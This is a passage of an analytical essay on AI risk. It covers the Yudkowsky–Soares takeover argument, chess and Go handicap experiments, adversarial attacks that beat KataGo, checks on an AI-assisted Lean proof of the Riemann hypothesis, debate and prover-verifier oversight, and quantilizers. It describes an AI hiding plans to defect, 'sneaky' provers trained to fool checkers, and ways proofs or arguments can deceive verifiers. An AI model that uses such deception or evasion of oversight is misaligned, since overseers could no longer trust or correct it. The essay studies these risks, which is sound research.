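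Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would lose to a superintelligent AI and have no second chance, because nobody would survive. Their answer to critics who ask exactly how an AI could kill everyone is that a novice can't say how a chess program will beat him either. The second part of their book tells a story about an AI called Sable that destroys humanity, but they offer it to illustrate one possibility and don't expect events to follow it.

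Failing to think of a method is weak evidence that none exists, especially in a domain people understand poorly, but it is no evidence that one does exist. People are confident that a chess program will beat a novice because such programs have done so in a vast number of games. There is no similar record of contests between superintelligences and humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely instead on comparisons such as the Aztecs' first encounter with Spanish guns. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés and his men out of their capital with heavy losses. Cortés captured it the next year with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, after smallpox had killed many of the defenders. An Aztec general who counted the Spaniards' guns would have missed the danger from both the allies and the disease, which supports the third premise. But the Aztecs were no less intelligent than the Spaniards, so their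 defeat is weak evidence of how much of an advantage intelligence alone gives.

*Resources for Chapter 6*, a page on the book's website, describes trying to counter or contain a superintelligence as "a dicey affair", which is a milder claim than the chapter's title, "We'd Lose".

### Can evidence count against it?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers little evidence and that nothing could prove it wrong. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and begin by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They therefore have an interest in the question, though that doesn't make them wrong. A reviewer for Reason similarly called the case "a daisy chain of thought experiments" in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*.

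Part of the complaint is that good behaviour by today's systems doesn't seem to count against the theory. Defenders of the book reply that both sides expect weak systems to be manageable and disagree about what happens the first time a system is strong enough to win. Observations of weaker systems can't settle that disagreement, but the theory may still be true even if the decisive test would come too late to be useful.

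This reply is logically sound, but it leaves people with little reason to be nearly certain. Most of the premises can be tested in advance, even if the conclusion may not be. It would count against the first premise if models became much more capable while cheating less on the hardest tasks, and against the third if superhuman systems stopped finding methods that surprised experts. The evidence on cheating so far is mixed, and the evidence on surprise mostly favours Yudkowsky and Soares.

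Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly objects that the book depends on unresolved matters. Doubts about several premises add up. If each of the four premises has a 90 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four hold is about 66 percent. At 70 percent each, it is 24 percent. Both figures would be alarming, but they are too low to support the certainty of the book's title.

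### Does it assume a conflict?

A strong chess program beats its opponent because its makers built it to win. A tutor's ability to beat his pupil is little evidence of his intentions. The third and fourth premises describe what would happen in a conflict, but they don't show that there would be one. Someone who puts the chance of a conflict at 5 percent can't get a risk above 5 percent from this argument, however sure they are that people would lose.

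Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that goals would differ, partly on the grounds that training for a stated objective doesn't reliably produce the intended goal. The shortcuts that real systems have found are some evidence for this.

People with different goals often trade instead of fighting, but trade requires each side to have something the other can't get more easily by other means. People might have little to offer a system that could build its own machines and power stations. Until it could do so, it would depend on them, which would give it a reason to cooperate but also a reason to hide any plan to stop cooperating later.

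### Chess with missing pieces

Another objection is that a large enough difference in resources can outweigh an advantage in intelligence. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tested this by playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after removing some of its pieces.

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. If one player is rated *d* points below another, the formula for the weaker player's expected score per game is:

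1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

titotal estimated his own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549, so with equal pieces he would score about once in 1.3 million games. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won about nine games in ten. He did this by avoiding risks and exchanging pieces whenever he could, because an extra queen matters more when fewer other pieces remain. He won about half his games when Stockfish lacked both bishops and about 2 percent when it lacked a rook.

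Readers of the experiment in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* replied that Stockfish was the wrong program to test. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that a perfect player would avoid. Another program, LeelaQueenOdds, learned to play without its queen against a model of strong human players. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run it, estimated that a person needed a blitz (fast chess) rating of about 2,550 on Lichess to break even against it. titotal's was 1,200. By the Elo formula, he would score about one point per 2,400 games, though the formula is crude for such large differences and he would do better with more time to think.

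LeelaQueenOdds benefited from exploiting the mistakes people tend to make. A contributor to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum thread about the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's games against Leela, says that the bot plays the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest and avoids exchanging pieces. The program did not need to be better at ordinary chess. The Spectator reports that Stockfish won a match against the standard version of Leela.

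The handicap that strong players need became clearer in November 2025, when players at the Jerusalem Club faced Leela in long games. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing without a rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2,166. Most of its wins came from tactics that players of this level can usually see if they have enough time. Everyone who beat it played with an accuracy of at least 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish.

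Leela can still lose at larger handicaps if the opponent is good enough. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to make a winning score over 30 blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the player without a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the speeds he allowed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

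titotal was right that there is a limit, but his first estimate of it was far too favourable to people. Leela's rook-odds results also suggest that people play about 600 Elo points better against it in long games than in blitz. If this carries over at all beyond chess, people would do much better in a slow conflict than in a fast one.

It is doubtful how far the chess comparison applies to the real world. titotal noted that the real world has secrets, betrayals and new technology, all of which help the more intelligent side. On the other hand, an AI discovered early might face the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity. His critics answered that a clever system in such a weak position would look for allies, hide or gather resources before starting a fight. A chess program can't prepare in this way because it has to start with the pieces on the board.

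Chaos, which limits weather forecasts, may also limit the advantage that intelligence gives in a conflict. AI Impacts argues that it prevents any mind from becoming very good at some skills that depend on prediction. One commenter on the chess experiment added that superior intelligence may show only on average over a long time and may not decide a single contest. For example, a side with a 55 percent chance of winning each independent round has a 99.9 percent chance of winning most of 1,001 rounds. A superintelligence would therefore have an advantage if it could break its plan into many small steps and correct its mistakes along the way. People would have a better chance if the outcome depended on one or two events that nobody could predict.

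### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

A system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness they can exploit. One commenter estimates that the Go program KataGo can give the world's best players a handicap of three or four stones and have an even game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe training another program to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat their program.

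The attacking program's most effective method was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, a mistake few human players would make. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur in the research group, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. The method also worked against other leading Go programs.

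The weakness was hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues, several of them from the same group, tested three defences. The first was a version of KataGo its developers had trained on positions from the attack. For the second, researchers repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it. The third used a different type of neural network. The researchers then trained new attackers against each finished defence, and these won 91, 81 and 78 percent of their games respectively. Most of the effective new attacks were again variations on the ring.

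These results refute the claim that the more capable player always wins. They are less reassuring about a real conflict, because the attackers trained against a fixed copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its defeats, and they could lose millions of games before finding a winning method. Against a superintelligence, people might get one attempt, and their opponent could adapt. A system that exceeded people in virtually every domain would also have few gaps that a human beginner would notice, although the systems before it might have many.

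Developers, however, have fixed copies of their own systems and can attack them as often as they like before release. This could reveal weaknesses that would help people stop a system, as well as situations in which it behaves badly. The difficulty of repairing KataGo suggests that such situations may be easier to find than to fix. Go players had not predicted the ring attack, and it took a computer search to find it, but they could understand why it worked once they saw the games.

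## Whether people can check a solution they do not understand

A player who did not know why the ring attack worked could still count the final position and see that KataGo had lost. Whether a solution is correct, why it works and whether people want its effects are separate questions, and people can answer one long before the others.

Factoring is a simple example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Someone looking for the two primes that multiply to 8,051 can try dividing by each prime in order and will succeed at the twenty-third, 83. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, a number with 250 digits, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a tiny fraction of a second.

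Multiplying the factors proves that they are right, but it doesn't show how anyone found them or whether publishing them would be a good idea. Many websites protect their traffic with keys that anyone could break by factoring a number a few times longer than RSA-250.

Checking a solution isn't always easier than finding one. A driver can check that a route through 50 towns is shorter than 2,000 kilometres by adding up the distances. To check that no shorter route exists, he has to rule out about 3 × 10^62 others, and even methods that eliminate most of them in large groups can take a long time. Safety claims often have this second form, because calling something safe often means claiming that there is no harmful way to trigger or use it.

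### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* and so on, for any number *s* greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from at the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, if true, the hypothesis would put the tightest possible limit on how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from the expected number.

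Alpöge (2026) reports, in a four-page note posted on 20 November, that he began working with Claude on 6 October. He drew on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a related problem about equations in finite number systems. To show that such an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero several times over at every solution, just as (*x* − 1)³ equals zero three times over at 1. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there are at most ten solutions.

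Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. One substitute is divisibility by a high power of a prime. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the new proof as a conflict between high divisibility and limited size. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 2^20 must be at least 1,048,576.

Alpöge writes that he guided the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler one, where he had two promising ideas to combine. Claude then proposed a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand links. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the breakthrough to 15 November. The next day Alpöge and Claude had a proof of a more general hypothesis,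 which also covers primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

Alpöge admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages. He published about 17.4 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, but no conventional proof. Many news outlets repeated his remark that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said this had been a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

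Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market the day before the announcement, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* notes. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any connection. The timing still gave outsiders good reason to want checks that did not depend on the company's word.

### What the checkers checked

In Lean, a large program translates what the author writes into a very simple logical language, and a small program, the kernel, checks each step of the translation. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same check whether a step came from a professor, a language model or a guess.

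On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof claimed to be verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: is the formal statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a fault in Lean? On 21 November, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, announced that Alpöge's proof met all four criteria. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces their statement.

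A valid proof is useful only if it proves the intended theorem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to suit their proof. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* points out that code can also redefine a symbol so that a hard theorem becomes trivially true. Two independent tools therefore compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib, and both found an exact match.

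Experts disagree about whether the Yang–Mills proof establishes the right theorem. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's code proves only a weak kind of existence. Under the official problem statement, that is not enough unless the author also proves further properties of the theory. The five physicists who reviewed the code had accepted that its theorem matched the official problem. Even a perfect checker can't settle this dispute, because it is about whether the formal statement captures what people meant.

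Compiling the code shows that Lean finds no errors in it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first to compile it, shortly before noon on the day of the announcement, and dozens of people had done so by the next day. ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild on a machine without a network connection produced an identical file of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

A Lean proof can compile and still assume what it is meant to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that users can add axioms to Lean, including false ones. Someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension that is less complete because it takes three further results as axioms. Root.cz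 says someone still has to check whether these axioms match the published theorems they stand for.

The kernel could contain a mistake. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in summer 2026 that briefly caused a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture to be accepted. Programmers have therefore written kernels in several languages, and according to Lean's slides (2026), disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. One of these kernels, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that Alpöge's results depend on and found no errors. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent.

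If three checkers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a flawed proof, and their faults were unrelated, all three would accept it one time in a billion. The real checkers share the same logic and some ideas, so their combined reliability is hard to calculate, but it must be much higher than that of a single checker. Sutherland put the probability that something odd is going on at "approximately zero", according to Xataka.

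Human referees have rarely reached such confidence about a long proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres packs more tightly than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to check the proof by computer. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, before all the checks were complete, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was already "98 or 99 percent certain" that it was correct. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces his comments, including his warning that people must make sure a Lean verification proves what they want it to prove.

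The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute awards the prize only after the solution has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

### A proof nobody understood and a proof nobody had finished checking

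Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, objected that the proof does not explain "why?", which he considers the real purpose of mathematics. He told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's four pages contain "nonsensical statements". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that the proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understood it yet.

*An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Terence Tao complained that people had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the proof and compared it to strip-mining. According to Understanding AI, he had explained in March that people value such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alpöge's files may contain those new ideas, but checking the proof by computer does not identify them.

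Mathematicians relied on proofs they did not fully understand long before AI. In 2019 Buzzard said that no human, alive or dead, knew all the details of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that people accepted it because senior experts did (Vice, *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*). But together those experts understood most of the argument, and Andrew Wiles could explain why he expected it to work. When Alpöge released his proof, no group of people could do the same for all of it.

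Within hours, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's doctoral supervisor, had studied the draft for months and called it credible, without major gaps. Masullo said it was not fit for submission. Many number theorists preferred to wait because an earlier attempt of his had failed. ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu“* describes experts as fairly sceptical.

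Alpöge could not fully explain his proof, and Conrad thought it "completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not understand. But Alpöge's proof was almost certainly correct, whereas nobody could yet be sure of Masullo's, even though Masullo could explain it. Someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, perhaps because another theorem depends on it, would learn more from Alpöge's files than from Masullo's draft.

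The gap in understanding soon began to close. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two much shorter Lean versions with the same theorems, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact version after five hours. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* notes that Alpöge had already called his own code "full of garbage obviously". The original length was therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the ideas.

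*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The first and hardest shows that certain sums over primes cannot be too large on arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2 would make those sums too large. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs every zero to the left of that line with one to the right. All the remaining zeros must therefore lie on the line.

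Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof is meant to follow the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen intermediate claims but does not yet prove any of them outright. By 1 December two other groups had produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. According to Root.cz, AI did much of the work on both, and nobody had completed an independent human review. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", that presents the main line of argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

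This is quick progress for twelve days, and it suggests that the proof does not depend on ideas people cannot learn. But most of these explanations also came partly from language models. A computer can check the Lean code behind an explanation, but not the English sentences that explain why a step works. Those sentences still need human readers who know enough to notice when a convincing explanation skips the difficult part.

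### Solutions that no one can state formally

Lean can check a proof only if the statement being proved is written in its formal language, and nobody knows how to write "this drug is safe" or "this policy is fair" in that language. People can write a model of the body or the economy and prove things about it, but those proofs don't establish that the real body or economy behaves like the model.

Suppose people in one country buy 100 million bottles of wine a year at £10 each, and the government wants to raise £95 million from them. An AI system proposes a tax of £1 a bottle and proves that it will raise this sum if a 10 percent rise in price cuts sales by 5 percent. Shoppers then start driving across the border to buy wine, sales fall by 40 percent, and the tax raises £60 million. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption about sales didn't account for shopping across the border.

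The same problem affects software, which is much easier to describe precisely. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so it did not cover faults like Rowhammer. A proof about a program can't rule out a method that works by breaking its assumptions about the machine.

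When a proof is impossible, people can test the solution, which also doesn't require understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. But a test reveals only the effects that someone measures. The eleventh-century householder could have checked that an air conditioner cooled the air by standing next to it, but if it had used CFCs, this test would not have revealed that they damage the ozone layer.

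People who understand why a solution works know what else to measure. Vane found that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Some prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so his discovery helped to explain why aspirin can cause stomach bleeding. Someone who had known this in 1899 would have had a reason to look for bleeding from the start. People therefore need some understanding of why a drug or policy works before they can judge whether they want all its effects.

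### Debate between AI systems

If people cannot evaluate a proposal themselves, a second AI system might be able to show them what is wrong with it. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) suggested having two systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

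The theoretical argument for debate compares it to a game. Suppose someone claims that White can force a win from a given chess position within fifty moves. One winning line would not prove this, because a proof would have to cover every reply Black could make. In a debate, one system plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only has to look at the final position of that one game. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true.

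In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can settle problems in the class NP, such as factoring, whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The debate result assumes that the debaters are perfect and that the judge never errs on the small points left to decide.

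The paper also reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels in total, the judge chose correctly 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent when it saw six random pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 48.2 percent. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and most real arguments contain claims that are harder to verify.

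In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a long story that the judge could not read. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Software confirmed that each quotation came from the story, so the judge always had some solid evidence. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions correctly after a debate and 60 percent without any help. Language models acting as judges answered 76 and 48 percent correctly. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found similar gains when debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On mathematics and other questions where everyone had the same information, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

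Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more basic difficulty in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020), after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could present a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that one of the steps must be wrong, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge could not tell the two cases apart.

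Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The smaller factor cannot exceed the number's square root, so the debater divides the range up to that point into 100 parts and claims of each part that it contains no factor. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater knows that one of the 100 claims is false. To say which one, he would have to make progress towards factoring the number, which may be beyond any existing computer. In this case he could show the judge the result of the quick test, but for most questions no such test exists.

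*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, offers a partial remedy. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, so it does not have to pick out the false one. The prover may then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

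In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a 99 percent probability of being true. The expected number of false claims is then one, which is enough to reject the argument. The prover can't gain by challenging any single estimate, because it can't locate the factor either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent.

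Their proof requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion much. An argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can meet this condition, but a long chain of reasoning usually can't. If a chain has 100 independent steps that must all be true, and each is 99.9 percent likely, the whole chain is 90 percent likely to hold. At 99 percent per step, this falls to 37 percent. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether language models can learn to play these roles well.

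Debate also leaves the final decision to a judge who may not understand the subject. People could learn from a debate that a proposed drug has a dangerous side effect if one of the debating systems knows about it, but not if neither system has thought of it.

### Answers that weaker checkers can follow

Another approach is to train a system to write solutions that less capable readers can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems. They first trained a language model only to reach correct answers. The model solved more problems, but people with little time to check its solutions misjudged them more often.

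The researchers then trained two models in turn. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward when the verifier accepted its correct solutions in a "helpful" role or its wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, so it became harder to fool in the next round.

Over several rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. They also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones. The same training can therefore make a model's solutions easier to judge or its errors harder to spot, depending on which role developers use. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers.

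The researchers needed known answers to label solutions as sneaky, and school mathematics problems have them. They couldn't label solutions this way for a question that nobody can answer. A solution to a school problem also fits on a page, and it's an open question whether this training would help with something as long as Alpöge's proof, where the main difficulty is how much mathematics a reader has to know.

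### Whether understanding can catch up

Go is useful for studying long-term effects because professional players have studied superhuman programs for years. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. They counted a move as novel if it produced a sequence that no earlier game in their records contained.

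The quality of human moves rose significantly after AlphaGo and its successors appeared. Players also made novel moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier novel moves. Players therefore seem to have improved partly by departing from traditional sequences, and not only by making fewer mistakes.

The study cannot show how much the players understood. Professionals now train with Go programs and memorise some of the programs' openings, and someone can repeat a strong move without knowing why it is strong. A superhuman program also graded the players, so those who copied such programs would score well even where the programs were wrong. Still, players also improved when they tried something new, which is encouraging because memorising old sequences does not prepare a player for positions nobody has seen.

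Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues studied understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by self-play. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with ones it had rejected, and looked for patterns in its neural network's activity that separated the two. Each pattern might represent a concept that AlphaZero uses. They kept the concepts that looked unfamiliar compared with human games and that another neural network could learn from a few examples.

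In the next stage, four leading grandmasters solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, saw AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the new puzzles than in the first set, with gains of between about 6 and 42 percentage points. Some of AlphaZero's ideas broke familiar principles, for instance by giving up material or moving a piece away from the main area of play for an advantage that appeared much later.

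Each grandmaster solved only a dozen or so puzzles in each stage, so the smallest gain is one puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts and how much from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers had also discarded every concept that another neural network could not learn quickly. The study is evidence that people can learn some of the concepts a superhuman system uses, but it doesn't measure how large a share they can learn.

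## Ways to limit harmful surprises and what they cost

When a system finds a harmful option, the obvious remedy is to forbid that option and let the system carry on. This worked for the tokamak, where the network still kept the gas stable after the researchers took away the coils that the physicists wanted to protect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this approach patching. They point out that it requires people to notice the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't ruin the system, and be able to replace the old version, all before the damage becomes serious.

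### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Even a fix made promptly may not last. If people forbid the option that scores highest on U, the next-best option is often a close variant, because whatever made the first one score well usually raises the scores of similar options too. Yudkowsky calls this problem the nearest unblocked strategy.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and organises files. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from its score for using heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise the other prohibited drugs too, and it looks into inventing a new one. When they forbid it to drug anyone by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin to volunteers. Finally it considers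 altering people's brains to make their own opiates, and by then it is too capable for the programmers to change it.

A milder version of this happened in British drug law. In April 2010 the government banned mephedrone, a stimulant that shops had been selling legally. Sellers soon offered a related compound, naphyrone, which the government banned in July. Similarly, most of the effective new attacks on repaired versions of the Go program KataGo were variations on the original ring attack.

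According to Arbital, the problem is expected only when a system searches for whatever achieves its goal, has too many options for people to check every one close to a forbidden option, and lacks a complete description of V. Tic-tac-toe does not meet these conditions, since someone who forbids the centre square knows exactly which moves remain. The tokamak network could control only a fixed set of coils, which may be why one ban was enough.

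A reader's comment on the page objects that sensible developers would never build a system that maximises a simple goal minus a list of exceptions, because the design is obviously hopeless. The reply is that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a very large set of options, whatever their designers call it. Developers can now also train a language model to judge whether a plan is harmful, which broadens each ban to cover many variants that nobody listed. A strong search may still find harmful plans that the model wrongly accepts.

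The alternative is to list what the system may do and forbid everything else. British law took this approach in 2016, when it banned the supply of all psychoactive substances except those it exempts, such as alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. This stops sellers from escaping the law by changing a molecule. It also bans any new substance by default, even one less harmful than alcohol.

A forbidden list allows all of A, the whole option space, except the few options people have ruled out. A permitted list allows only options that people have chosen from C, the ones they have considered. A permitted list of complete plans rules out every discovery, but a list of permitted steps leaves room for new combinations. With 100 permitted steps, there are 10^20 possible ten-step plans. For example, a program that writes proofs may prove a new theorem using only the permitted rules of logic.

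Restricting an AI to a list of permitted steps works well in mathematics, because no sequence of valid steps does any harm in itself. In chemistry, however, two permitted ingredients can make a poison. The list is safe only if every combination of steps on it is safe, which people can rarely check.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how much more likely an option can become than if a trusted source were choosing, rather than simply allowing or forbidding it as a list does. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the trusted source might be a distribution of the actions that people would probably take. The system ranks these actions by a utility function, U, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

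For any action *a*, this gives a simple bound:

probability that the quantilizer picks *a* ≤ (probability that the trusted source picks *a*) / *q*

Suppose one in 10,000 of the source's proposals is harmful and *q* is 0.01. Out of a million proposals, about 100 are harmful, and the quantilizer chooses at random from the 10,000 with the highest U. In the worst case, all 100 harmful proposals are among these 10,000, so the chance of picking one is at most 1 in 100. An ordinary maximiser would always pick a harmful proposal if that proposal had the highest U.

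The bound also applies to expected harm, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity. Expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the trusted source acted alone. This holds even if people don't know what the harms are or how U differs from V.

The same limit applies to good surprises. If the source proposes a brilliant option once in a million times, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 picks it at most once in 10,000. Reducing *q* to 0.001 raises that limit to 1 in 1,000, but also raises the limit on harm to 1 in 10. Changing *q* can't favour brilliant options over harmful ones, because both limits move together. A quantilizer also can't pick an option that the source would never propose.

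If the system only makes proposals and people decide which to use, people can ask for many proposals. In 10,000 attempts, they could expect the brilliant option about once at best, along with as many as 100 harmful ones. They would benefit only if they could tell the brilliant option from the harmful ones.

Developers already use something similar. Gao's team, for example, had a language model write *n* answers and picked the one with the highest rating. That makes any particular answer at most *n* times as likely as it would otherwise be. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this as a simpler method that is almost as good, and notes that training from human ratings usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Farquhar and colleagues point out, however, that distance from the original model has no direct connection to danger.

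The guarantee weakens when a system makes many decisions. If each one carries a 1 percent chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful decision in 100 is about 63 percent. A harmful plan can also consist of steps that are individually common. If a plan takes three steps and people would take each one 1 time in 100, they would complete the plan one time in a million. But if a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 chooses each step separately, every step could become certain, making the whole plan certain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but it relies on the assumption that the costs are independent.

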